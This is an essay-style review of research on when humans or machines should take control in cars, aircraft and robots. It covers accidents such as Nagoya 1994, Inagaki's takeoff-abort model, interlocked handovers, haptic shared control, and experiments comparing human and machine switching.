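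Harel's *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design* includes two Air France accidents among cases whose lessons seem to conflict. At an air show in 1988, an A320 flew very low and slowly over an airfield. When the captain pulled back to climb over the trees ahead, the aircraft's stall protection kept the nose from rising as far as he wanted. The aircraft hit the trees and three people died. The investigators blamed the low, slow flight and the late use of engine power. Without the stall protection, the aircraft might well have stalled. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its stall protection. One of the pilots held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Stall protection might have saved them, but it depended on the sensors that had failed.

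### What drivers accepted

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai at Tsukuba compared warnings and actions in a moving-base driving simulator, which tilts and shakes to imitate a car. Their first study, *Support by Warning or by Action* (2007), gave drivers a warning, an automatic safety action or no help when their intentions did not fit the traffic. Warnings and actions both helped to prevent accidents. How well drivers accepted them depended on the situation, and drivers accepted a machine that started the change in control as long as it could not take them by surprise.

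*Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) describes two situations from the preliminary experiments, both with a slow car ahead. In one, a fast car has just overtaken the driver, who begins to pull out behind it without noticing a second fast car. The computer makes the wheel stiff or impossible to turn. In the other, the driver keeps glancing at the mirror to find a gap. The computer silently prepares the emergency brake and applies it if the car ahead suddenly slows.

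Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers accepted the automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did. They suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want.

This is plausible, but the situations also differ in whether the driver can see why the machine acted. A driver who looks up during automatic braking sees the reason straight ahead, but one whose wheel locks may see no reason at all. Inagaki and Itoh report that drivers did not always appreciate the safety actions when they failed to understand the system's intent, even though accidents had become much rarer. Drivers may therefore mind the lack of an explanation more than the block itself. Showing drivers the hidden car before stiffening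 the wheel would help to test this.

Soft protection is an obvious compromise, and drivers sometimes prefer it. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared it with warnings in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (2008). Both were effective, but warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and drivers who reasoned incorrectly about the situation could undo the benefit of soft protection. In Inagaki's example, a driver who wants to change lanes hears a warning, sees a car far behind and concludes that there is plenty of time, but the warning is about another car in the blind spot. This reasoning is sensible given what the driver can see, and it would also lead them to push through the stiff steering wheel that soft protection uses.

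The computer in the studies that Inagaki and Sheridan summarize never misjudged the traffic or the driver, so the results show how drivers respond to a perfect system. Drivers who had sometimes felt the wheel lock for no reason would probably accept hard protection even less. They might also get into the habit of pushing through soft protection, which would lower the 85% in the example above.

### Who should decide whether to stop a takeoff

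Inagaki made a similar argument about professional pilots. If an engine fails or catches fire during takeoff, pilots should stop only if they have not yet reached the takeoff decision speed, V1. The rule is simple, but Inagaki notes that pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to stop by pulling back the throttles. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 72 meters every second. Inagaki cites an analysis from the FAA in which 58% of overrun accidents from 1959 to 1990 happened after pilots had wrongly rejected a takeoff above V1.

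In his probability model, the pilot has just received an alert that an engine has failed, but the alert may be false. The pilot may also hesitate without reaching a view, or misread the situation, since a burst tire or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. The model assigns a loss to each wrong or late decision, then compares the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer does.

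Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide whether to abort a takeoff. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the choice depends on circumstances such as the reliability of the alert and the consequences of each error. The model therefore shows that authority should shift as the aircraft accelerates, but it gives no single speed for the shift.

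A later simulator study supports the assumption about hesitation. Harris and Khan (2018), in *Response time to reject a takeoff*, measured how quickly 16 professional pilots rejected a takeoff at different speeds. They responded faster as the speed increased, until just before V1, when a delay does the most harm. At that point their response times rose sharply to their highest level.

The model also suggests leaving the decision with the pilot but displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead of the usual "engine failure" alert. With the usual alert, the pilot has to take the aircraft's speed into account, because an engine failure means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that the "Go" and "Abort" messages worked better than the usual one in a simulator. But an "Abort" message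 can become wrong a second after it appears, once the aircraft passes V1. They called this "time-fragility", argued that it could affect pilots' trust, and proposed a display that would make it visible.

In a companion experiment the same year, Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested whether better messages were enough. They simulated takeoffs in a twin-engine aircraft and varied the display and who had authority. The pilot always decided in the manual mode, while in the adaptive mode the computer could take over and continue the takeoff if it determined that the pilot could no longer begin to stop before V1. The new messages significantly reduced overruns, but some still happened in the manual mode, whereas none happened in the adaptive mode.

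This is good evidence that better displays do not remove the need for a fast decision. The adaptive mode's perfect record is less impressive, because a computer that continues the takeoff whenever it is too late to stop will avoid overruns almost by definition. A harder test would be a failure that leaves the aircraft unable to fly, such as bird strikes in both engines, because continuing would then be a mistake. Two decades later, pilots still make this decision on airliners.

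### What should trigger a takeover

Any machine that takes control by itself needs a trigger. Inagaki describes three kinds, and each fails in its own way.

*Critical events* are the simplest trigger because they do not require a theory of how the person thinks. Engineers define an event, such as an engine failure or a car ahead braking hard, and the machine acts when it detects one. But an event indicates little about the person's state, so the machine treats a pilot who has the problem under control the same as one who is overwhelmed. It also does not respond to events that the designers did not foresee.

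*Measurements of the operator* can let a machine adapt to the individual. It might track heart rate, pupil size or performance, and take over some of the work when the readings suggest overload. But these readings fluctuate for many reasons, some people dislike constant monitoring, and help triggered by a drop in performance may come late. Readings can also be ambiguous. In one of Inagaki's examples, a car with lane-keeping support detects that the driver has hardly steered for a while and might hand the steering back. The driver may only be bored, but if they are falling asleep, handing back the steering has the same drawback as in the HAVEit car. In *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, Saito, Itoh and Inagaki say that existing drowsiness detectors tend to be unreliable. They tested a scheme in which the driver and the machine both steer, which is meant to identify drowsiness while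 keeping the car in its lane.

*Models of the operator* are meant to predict trouble. One type compares a pilot's actions with a library of scripts. If no script matches, it looks for a plan that fits the pilot's known goals, and if it finds none, it passes the actions to an error monitor. A model can also check for early signs of trouble, such as declining performance on a minor task. But no model covers everything a competent person might do, so a model may classify an unusual but sensible action as an error. The machine may also surprise operators by acting on a prediction they cannot see.

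The two driving cases need different triggers. Automatic braking combines a critical event with a simple measurement of whether the driver is pressing the pedal. Blocking a lane change requires a model of what the driver intends, because the machine has to act before the car has moved far. This is another reason to be more confident about machines that supply a missing action than about those that stop a wrong one.

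### Takeovers in real aircraft

The best real example of a machine that takes control in a defined situation is probably the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) on fighter aircraft. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, and a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. Warnings don't always work for conscious pilots either. In a study cited by Inagaki of airliners that flew into the ground between 1987 and 1996, late warnings or improper pilot responses accounted for 38% of the accidents.

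In the early version that Inagaki describes, the system warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the system does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the system takes control, flies the aircraft away from the ground and hands control back when the danger has passed. It therefore has change authority in both directions.

The US Air Force began using Auto-GCAS on F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s it credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In one 2016 case, a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft dived at supersonic speed until the system leveled the wings and pulled up.

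The conditions of the break-even calculation are unusually favorable here. The system acts so late that an alert pilot would almost always have pulled up already, so false takeovers are rare. A false takeover usually causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing, while a missed one destroys an aircraft and often kills someone. The system's success is weak evidence about machines that have to act earlier or in traffic. In its 2026 report, USAARL still calls adaptive automation in military aviation only a potential solution to the misuse of automation that pilots switch on themselves.

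Automatic emergency landing works on a longer timescale. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020 for a small propeller aircraft, can take over when the pilot is incapacitated. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if it detects that the pilot is not responding. It then selects an airport, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands and stops the aircraft.

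Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came in December 2025, on a twin-engine King Air flying to an airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. A summary by the Royal Australian Air Force presents a landing after a loss of cabin pressure as an example of trusted automation that reduced risk when seconds mattered. According to the aircraft's operator, Autoland started automatically when cabin pressure fell too low. A pilot without oxygen at that height would soon pass out, so low pressure is a reasonable sign of incapacitation. But both pilots were wearing oxygen masks and were fully conscious. They could have switched the system off but decided to let it land the aircraft while they watched, ready to take over.

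## The view that either side may start a change

Autoland took control of the King Air near Denver without being asked by the pilots, who could have switched it off at any moment. Researchers call a system *mixed-initiative* when both the person and the machine can start a change in who has control.

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, favor mixed initiative because letting only one side decide on changes causes problems. If only the machine decides, it can react quickly, but operators cannot step in when they believe it is behaving wrongly. If only the operator decides, performance suffers whenever the operator is slow, mistaken, busy or out of radio contact. Tessier and Dehais also complain that designers tend to treat the operator as an infallible last resort.

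When either side may start a change, fewer needed changes are missed, but more needless ones are made. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the person starts 90% of needed changes, the machine starts 80%, and their lapses are independent. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If the person makes a needless change on 2% of trips and the machine on 5%, about 7% of trips will have at least one.

The usual reply is that a needless change by the machine does little harm, because the person can reverse it. This is the weak form of the principle that people should be in command. As before, its weakness is that the person has to notice a change before reversing it, and there are more changes to notice when both parties start them.

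### Too little control and too much

When either side may start a change, the human and the machine can lose track of who is in control. This may cause a *control deficit*, in which each leaves control to the other, or a *control surplus*, in which both try to control at once, as when a driver steers around a pothole and the lane-keeping motor pulls the car back towards it.

The HAVEit team considered a deficit of control more dangerous in a car than a surplus. A deficit may cause a crash, whereas a surplus mainly annoys the driver, and the car can resolve it by giving the driver a larger share of control. This ranking depends on the machine giving way when a person pushes against it.

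### The Nagoya accident

On April 26, 1994, the co-pilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying by hand on the approach to Nagoya, Japan. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs what followed. At about 1,070 feet, the co-pilot accidentally triggered a lever that commands a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The thrust rose, and the aircraft leveled off above its approach path. The captain noticed and told the co-pilot to disengage go-around mode and descend back to the path. The co-pilot pushed the control wheel forward.

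Thirteen seconds after the lever was triggered, both autopilots came on while the aircraft was still in go-around mode. The cockpit recording gives no clear sign that either pilot announced this. The autopilot was now set to climb while the co-pilot was trying to descend, using the elevators (the hinged surfaces on the tail) to push the nose down. His push did not disconnect the autopilot, which compensated by tilting the whole horizontal stabilizer the other way. Within about 18 seconds, the stabilizer had moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit.

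For a while the two efforts roughly cancelled out, and the aircraft carried on down the approach. The autopilots were on for about 30 seconds. They had been off for some 14 seconds when the captain took the controls at about 510 feet, but the stabilizer was still where they had left it. An automatic function then added thrust because the wing was nearing a stall, and the thrust pitched the nose up further. The captain decided to go around after all. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed, stalled and fell onto the airport, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

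The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission named twelve causal factors, including that the crew did not sufficiently understand the mode change or the effect of overriding the autopilot, that the manufacturer's manual was unclear on both, and that no alarm directly warned the crew that the stabilizer and elevators were working against each other. An existing modification would have disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet, but Airbus had only recommended it, and the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft. After the accident, the French and other authorities made it compulsory. The US National Transportation Safety Board wanted to go further and have the autopilot disconnect at any altitude and in any mode, with an alert whenever the stabilizer moved.

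The crew at Nagoya started both changes themselves, by triggering the lever and engaging the autopilots. The accident is therefore poor evidence against letting machines start changes, though people sometimes cite it as a case of a machine seizing control. It is much better evidence that a system in which two parties can act needs a rule for ending disagreements. The co-pilot's push temporarily gave him more of the control but did not disengage the autopilot. The modification made the same push a way of taking control.

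The Commission doubted that training could solve the problem. It argued that people reason less well in an emergency, and that routine training can prepare them only to a limited extent for functions they rarely use. It asked for a review of the automatic flight system's design with these limits in mind.

### Handing over without letting go

Two pilots avoid both deficit and surplus by announcing and acknowledging each change of control. The HAVEit team built a version of this into its cars and called it an *interlocked transition*. A change counts as complete only when the party that started it has clear evidence that the other has taken part. A handover from the car to the driver works like this:

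1. The car predicts that it will soon reach a limit, for example because conditions ahead are beyond its sensors.
2. It asks the driver to take over, and continues to drive.
3. It checks for signs that the driver has done so: hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a press of the button for a lower level of automation.
4. Once it has such a sign, it withdraws, and responsibility moves to the driver along with control.
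5. If no sign comes, the alarms escalate and the car makes its safe stop.

The interlock splits change authority between starting a change and completing it. Either party may start a change, but the other must accept it before it is completed, except in an emergency or at the fifth step. A deficit, where neither has control, becomes unlikely because the car keeps control until the driver has taken it. Both may briefly have control at once, but at motorway speed this is better than neither having it.

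The third step is the weak point because a driver can have hands on the controls and apply force to them without understanding the traffic. The Nagoya co-pilot would have passed such a test because he was pushing hard on the control wheel. A camera that also checks where the driver is looking would help, though a driver can look at the road without noticing what is happening on it.

In 2011, Schieben and colleagues reported testing these transitions with drivers. When the car started a handover because the driver seemed drowsy or distracted, drivers understood what was happening and accepted it well. The researchers also compared several ways for the driver to start a change, using the accelerator, the brake or the steering wheel. Drivers understood all of them, but some matched their expectations better than others, and the detailed analysis showed room for improvement. The results are encouraging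 about whether people can learn the scheme, but they are weaker evidence of how a driver would respond to the fifth step when meeting it for the first time after two years of uneventful motorway trips.

### Who may take what from whom

Researchers in Toulouse, at the aerospace laboratory ONERA and the aeronautics school ISAE, tried to enable a computer to detect such conflicts. In *Authority management in human-robot systems*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010) focused on who has authority over each *resource* rather than on how autonomous a robot is. A resource can be a physical thing such as the steering, a task, a goal, a piece of information, or a limit such as a safe distance from obstacles.

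They define three rights over a resource, each stronger than the last. *Access* is the right to use it when it is free. *Pre-emption* is the right to take it from the other party at any time. A *control guarantee* prevents the other party from taking it back. Each right is held relative to a particular party, so an operator may be able to pre-empt the robot but not a safety officer. Strengthening one party's rights also weakens the other's, since a control guarantee for the robot ends the operator's right of pre-emption.

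| One party has | The other has | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | Each must wait for the other to let go |
| Access | Pre-emption | The second party can always take over; the first must wait |
| No access | Pre-emption | Only the second party can use the resource |
| Pre-emption | Pre-emption | Each can take it from the other, again and again |

The table shows a problem for mixed initiative. If both sides have only access, they cannot fight over the steering, but neither can take over from a partner who has fallen asleep or broken down. To cover each other's lapses, both need pre-emption, and only this arrangement, in the last row, lets them keep taking control back from each other indefinitely. Interlocks and safe stops help manage this problem by adding conditions on when a party may use its right.

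Mercier and colleagues draw the possible states as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens sit in circles that represent states and move when an event fires a transition between them. They also draw the robot's plan as a graph of which resources depend on which others. To reach a waypoint, for instance, the robot needs its navigation task, which requires energy, a known position, the steering and a safe distance from obstacles. In this model, a conflict means that either a resource has disappeared while something still depends on it, or two users hold a resource that only one can use.

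Suppose the robot is driving to a waypoint and the operator grabs the joystick. Both hold the steering, so the software detects a conflict. It first looks for a new plan that keeps the existing rights unchanged. The operator has pre-emption, so the robot gives way and replans. If the operator then drives too close to a wall, the safe distance disappears from the graph. When no plan within the existing rights can restore it, the software looks for one that changes them, and the robot may temporarily gain pre-emption over the steering to back away. If that fails, the software drops a goal.

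This machine changes who has change authority while the system is running. Mercier and colleagues call the criteria for doing so "meta-authority" and leave them to future work. One can still read the procedure as a fixed rule the designers wrote, like HAVEit's rule for emergencies. But "no other plan works" is a loose condition that depends on how good the planner is, so a poor planner would take the steering from the operator more often.

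### Changes that one side does not see

A person and a machine can conflict without struggling over the controls. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais modelled two real cases in which each lost track of what the other was doing.

The first involved the autopilot of an MD-88 airliner. The pilot set a target altitude, which armed a function to level the aircraft off there. As the aircraft neared the target, the autopilot switched itself into a mode for leveling off smoothly, and this disarmed the original function. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb, which cancelled the leveling mode. Together the two changes left nothing to stop the climb, and the aircraft went through its target altitude. The pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but the function had armed and was later disarmed by the autopilot's mode change.

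The second happened by chance in July 2011, during a test of ONERA's Ressac helicopter drone. The drone was flying itself to the first of three waypoints when it started to rain. A safety pilot disengaged the automation and brought the drone in by hand, accidentally passing over the first waypoint. The software could not detect that the pilot had taken over, and it marked that leg as complete. When the rain stopped, the pilot re-engaged the automation and the drone set off for the second waypoint. The team had expected it to head for the first, so they took this for a failure and began to panic.

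In the Petri nets, both cases appear as a deadlock, in which one side is waiting for an event that can no longer happen. At Ressac, the message "first waypoint reached" was sent while the human side of the procedure was suspended, so it never registered. An engineer can search a design for such deadlocks before anyone flies it. Pizziol and colleagues offer two repairs. The designer can remove one side's right to make the change alone, or make sure that the other side is informed. They concede that the second repair is uncertain when the other side is a person, who may miss or misread the message.

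### Operators who missed the conflict

An experiment at ISAE tested how often people miss the message. Participants supervised a ground robot searching for targets, and took manual control to identify each one on video. While they were doing this, the experimenters simulated a failing battery, and the robot began returning to base by itself. The screen showed the change in three ways: the battery icon went from green to orange, the mode display blinked from "manual" to "supervised", and a line of green text reported the return to base. The operator and the robot could each take the steering from the other, so this system belongs in the last row of the table.

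Mercier and colleagues report that 10 of 14 participants kept trying to identify the target. (Tessier and Dehais, apparently describing the same experiment, report nine of 13.) Most of the ten were still trying after 50 seconds. The other four worked out what was happening in 6 to 35 seconds.

Tessier and Dehais explain this by *attentional tunneling*, in which people concentrate so hard on one thing that they miss everything else. They cite flight simulator experiments in which pilots in conflict with an automatic system neglected visual and audible alarms. They describe a vicious circle in which the conflict narrows the operator's attention, so the operator misses the information that would explain the conflict, and it continues.

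The eye-tracking data from the robot experiment support a slightly different explanation. Of the ten participants who persisted, only three looked at none of the alarms. The other seven looked at one or two and still did not understand. All four who succeeded had looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign. Part of the problem was probably that "supervised" and "return to base" indicated what the robot was doing but not why. The alarms were also rather weak, and green does not usually signal a problem.

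A second experiment used a much blunter message. The software removed the video picture for four seconds and showed "Battery failure, robot returning to base" in its place. Ten of 12 participants gave up control at once. The other two said that they had understood but thought there was time left before the battery ran out. They held on for 26 and 50 seconds. (Tessier and Dehais count nine of 11, with the same two exceptions.)

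The groups were small, and the message differed from the first set of alarms in its wording as well as in blocking the view, so the experiments can't show which change caused the improvement. Even so, the improvement is large. The message cleared up the misunderstanding of the two who held on, but they still had an informed disagreement about the battery, which better alarms could not settle. Hiding the picture would be a bad idea if the robot were about to hit someone, and in an aircraft it could block the instrument the pilot most needed.

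The team hoped to send such messages only when an operator needed them. Its software combined gaze and heart rate into an estimate of tunneling, and in two sample cases the estimate matched what the experimenters had seen.

### Robots that both sides can switch

In the ISAE experiment, the robot took over only when its battery failed. *Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes a test of a fuller version, in which the operator and a program could each switch a robot between remote control and autonomous navigation. The program compared the robot's progress towards its goal with the progress expected of an expert, and switched when the robot fell too far behind.

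In a simulated disaster site, letting either side start a switch worked better than letting only the operator do so. The robot navigated better, and operators did better on a demanding second task and had a lower workload. The trial with a real robot exposed two problems. The program had too little information about the context to determine when a switch made sense, and operators and the program conflicted over control. These problems are probably connected. A program that measures only progress may treat an operator who slows down to look into a doorway as being in difficulty. The program then takes over, and the operator takes control back.

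Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*. Their program also used information about the operator's state and intentions, and ranked its reasons for switching by how critical they were. In simulation, it produced fewer conflicts over control and fewer collisions than the earlier program. The operator and the program had the same rights in both designs, and the improvement came from using the right to switch more selectively.

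### Two forces on one steering wheel

Some researchers would avoid handovers altogether. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and a motor both turn the steering wheel continuously. The driver feels which way the automation is steering as a force on the wheel, and can yield to it or overpower it without switching the automation off. Soft protection uses a similar force, but only to resist dangerous actions.

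de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, turned ten years of classroom debates on this idea into an article, with each author arguing a position. Abbink makes the case for sharing. Drivers who hand over the steering stop paying attention and are slow to return when the automation fails, while drivers who share it never leave. In one simulator study, the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing control stayed in their lane, and all those who had handed over control drove off the road.

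De Winter replies that a total failure immediately before a curve is about the worst possible luck, and that sharing has only small everyday benefits. On a narrow simulated road, drivers strayed on average 8.7 centimeters from the center of the lane without help and 7.4 centimeters with it. They also drove faster with the help, at 113 instead of 106 kilometers per hour. When the driver and the motor steer the same way, the forces can be too faint to feel, so drivers may not know whether the system is on.

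His strongest numbers concern emergencies. They come from a simulator study in which the car had to steer around a pedestrian. If the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%, he calculates the following for 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and strong motor | 55 |
| Driver and weak motor | 228 |

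The driver causes most of the extra collisions by not steering the right way in time. De Winter adds that automation would still do better than sharing even if it failed in a quarter of emergencies. But the calculation starts from 1,000 real emergencies and leaves out swerves the automation would make for no reason, which could far outnumber the real emergencies, as with automatic braking. The automation in the study also disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver could not have corrected a false swerve.

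Abbink does not dispute automatic emergency maneuvers, which act faster than any driver could. He also accepts that trading control is best once manufacturers take responsibility for what the automation does. The remaining disagreement is largely about who has to catch the machine's mistakes in ordinary driving. Petermeijer, who tries to reconcile the two positions, would trade control on simple roads, where the car can give long notice of a handover or bring itself to safety, and share it where the limits of the automation are unclear. He also objects to Abbink's case on the grounds that drivers can have their hands on the wheel without paying attention. In Petermeijer's own test-track study, the automation steered uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Those with shared control corrected the steering but had to push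 against the motor. On the whole, drivers preferred shared control.

With control moving back and forth continuously, a separate change authority might seem to have nothing left to do. The mathematics suggests otherwise. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, review systems that blend the two steering commands by a formula:

u = λu<sub>h</sub> + (1 − λ)u<sub>c</sub>

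Here u<sub>h</sub> is the driver's command, u<sub>c</sub> is the computer's, and λ is the driver's share, from 0 to 1. If the driver steers 10 degrees left, the computer steers 5 degrees right and λ is 0.8, the wheels turn 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 degrees left. The control distribution is the value of λ. Change authority is permission to alter λ, and it can belong to the driver, the computer or, in designs that fix λ in advance, nobody.

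The formula also shows why sharing control cannot always replace a decision. If λ is 0.5 and the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle while the computer steers 10 degrees right, the car goes straight into the obstacle.

Systems with a motor on the steering column have no single λ, because the result depends on how stiff the motor and the driver's arms are. The self-adjusting controller that Izadi and Ghasemi simulated gives one weight to the driver's intended steering angle and another to the automation's, so whoever sets these weights largely decides in advance whose intention counts for more. Designers also give the driver the final say if they choose a motor that the driver can always overpower.

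### Designing for what each side needs from the other

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) make the more radical objection that designers have spent too long on levels of automation and on who may change them. They write that mixed initiative is more flexible than older schemes, but that in practice it is still mainly about assigning tasks and the authority to act, while good teams depend on much more.

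They argue that a designer can learn little from a level, even about the machine. A car that can follow an empty road but not deal with traffic is semi-autonomous if its task is driving, and fully autonomous if its task is following empty roads. The designer also can't use levels to predict what will happen if a machine moves up one, and can only find out by building it.

Designers who take this view would start from *interdependence*. For each step of a task, they list what the person and the machine need from each other. Some needs are hard, meaning that the work cannot go on until they are met, as when a machine must wait for approval. Others are soft. People can do their jobs without hearing "I'm running late" or "It has started to rain", but the team works better when somebody says so.

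In one of their examples, a computer lists options and then waits for the person to ask before it selects one. A designer could let the computer select without waiting. This is a step up on a scale of automation, but the list of needs shows that the person loses the chance to direct the selection and a view of the options that the computer rejected.

The method would probably have revealed the problem with the Ressac drone. The software needed to detect when the safety pilot had switched it off, and the team needed to know which leg of the flight the software had recorded as current. A table of who may take control from whom includes neither need. The drone's control rights were clear, since the safety pilot could always take over and did so.

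Johnson and colleagues present an argument and a method but do not test the method against other designs. Their method also still involves authority. In their worked example, the computer depends on the person for approval, so somebody has decided that the computer may not proceed without that approval. The ISAE participants who held on to control of the robot after reading about the battery had the information they needed. Their goals still conflicted with the robot's, and the battery was running down while this went on.

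## Experiments on who chooses better when to switch

When a person and a machine disagree about who should be in control, it helps to know which of them usually makes the better choice. Researchers have been testing this since about 1990, mostly with students at computer screens. People did better in some experiments and machines in others, but several experiments did not compare the two directly.

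A fair comparison gives both groups the same task, information and levels of automation, and varies only who may switch between the levels. But whoever switches also determines how much automation the group gets. If a machine turns on an autopilot twice as often as people do, its group may do better because it gets more help, even if the machine picks worse moments. To separate the effort of choosing from the amount of help, researchers can pair each participant who controls the switches with a *yoked control*, a partner who gets the same switches at the same times but cannot influence them.

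### Early experiments with several tasks at once

In a typical early experiment, participants do several jobs at once that are loosely modelled on work in a cockpit. They might use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, pump fuel between tanks and watch gauges for faults. A computer can take over one of the jobs. Inagaki summarizes four such experiments, whose results seem to conflict.

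Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) compared having participants always track the circle, having the computer always track it, and letting participants decide when the computer should track it. Participants managed the resource task more efficiently when they could decide. This is evidence that letting people choose is better than a fixed allocation, but the computer never decided when to switch, so the experiment doesn't show whether people or machines make that decision better.

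Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues (1993) compared a computer that needed approval before it took over with one that took over by itself, and found slightly worse results when it didn't need approval. The computer chose when to switch in both cases, so the experiment tested the value of consent.

The other two experiments favored machine switching. Harris, Goernert and colleagues (1994) found that human switching might be less beneficial than machine switching when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993) found that tired participants were less likely to turn on the automation, even when they were supposed to use it.

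These results conflict less than they seem to. To switch well, a person has to notice that they need help, decide to use it and act on the decision. People can do all three when they are rested and their workload changes slowly, and they also know what they plan to do next, which is information the machine lacks. A sudden surge in work leaves little time for these steps, and fatigue makes people put off switching.

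In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, Montgomery (2001) ran a more direct comparison for NASA. Seventeen students kept two water reservoirs within safe limits, clicked on a bar whenever it turned red, and reset any of four gauges that rose too high. The computer could take over only the gauges. In one condition, the students turned this help on and off themselves. In the others, the computer turned it on when their performance fell below a threshold, and either the student or the computer turned it off.

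Students averaged 1,714 points when they controlled every switch and 1,367 in the worst of the machine-switching conditions, but the averages were almost the same, at 1,872 and 1,869, when Montgomery added estimated points for the machine's resets. Students had earned points for a gauge only if they reset it themselves, and the instructions told them that they could score more by keeping the gauges. Neither arrangement kept the reservoirs safer. Gauge alarms were handled correctly 86% of the time with human switching and 95% with machine switching, a difference Montgomery attributes to heavier use of the automation.

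Students lost track of who was in charge less often when they controlled the switches, an advantage that did not depend on the scoring. When they lost track, they sometimes pressed a gauge key while the computer was already handling the gauges. This happened on about 1% of screen updates when students controlled the switches, about 6% when the computer turned the automation on, and about 9% when the computer switched it in both directions.

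In a second experiment, with 18 students, the computer signalled when to switch in either direction but left the student to press the key. Two-way switching then no longer caused more of these errors than one-way switching. This supports designs in which the machine can propose a change but not make it, at least when the person has time to respond.

### Workload and the effort of choosing

Deciding when to switch is itself a task. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) gives the clearest measure of the burden it adds. The paper reports two experiments, each of which began with 40 students and kept the data of 36. In the first, scalp electrodes recorded brain activity, and a computer estimated each participant's engagement from the ratio of faster to slower brain waves. The computer switched the tracking task between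 manual and automatic to keep engagement steady. In the second, participants pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking. Both experiments had a yoked group.

| Group | Reported workload (0 to 100) | Error in managing fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Switched by their own brain signals | 58.6 | 160 |
| Yoked partners of that group | 63.3 | 146 |
| Switched by pressing a key | 73.5 | 183 |
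| Yoked partners of that group | 60.5 | 128 |

The people who pressed the key reported more workload and managed fuel worse than their partners. Since the partners got the same automation at the same times, the difference probably comes from having to watch one's own performance, decide when to press the key, and press it.

Bailey and colleagues instead emphasize that workload was 20.3% lower with brain signals than with the key, with no significant difference in performance. This comparison is less fair because it spans two experiments with different equipment and different periods of automation. Still, the two yoked groups reported similar workloads, which suggests the experiments were reasonably comparable.

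The machine seems to have helped mainly by sparing people the decision of when to switch. The experiment is not evidence that it timed the switches well, because students whose own brain signals set the schedule did not perform significantly better than partners who got a schedule meant for somebody else.

The key was also awkward to use, because a minute of help took six presses. Most participants used automatic tracking for only about 7% of the session. Those who pressed the key more tracked worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the extra burden of pressing it, but people who were already struggling may have pressed it more. Calhoun criticized this kind of interface, and a better one might reduce the burden considerably.

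People may also choose a level of help that doesn't suit them. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) asked students to tell brief lines and tones from slightly longer ones, with help from a computer that was right 90% of the time. In the first experiment, 36 students could change the level of help whenever they liked. In the second, 32 others had to stay at one of two levels. At the lower level, they answered first and could change their answer after seeing the computer's. At the higher level, the computer answered and they had three seconds to veto its answer.

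The students without a choice generally did better. Thropp and colleagues suggest that this was because students with a choice spent effort attending to the options, failed to recognize when they needed more help, and preferred ways of working that were not the most effective. However, no machine did any switching, and the comparison is again between separate experiments. The scores in the second experiment also count only answers given after the computer's advice, while some of the averages for the first include earlier answers, which exaggerates the gap.

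In the second experiment, users did clearly better at the level with a veto, scoring 2.27 compared with 1.77 at the lower level, on a scale where 0 means guessing. Yet the students who could choose spent only 30% of their time at the level with a veto when doing one task and 41% when doing two. A computer that correctly classifies 90% of targets and 90% of non-targets would score about 2.6 without human help, so even the vetoes may have done more harm than good.

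### Performance when the settings are the same

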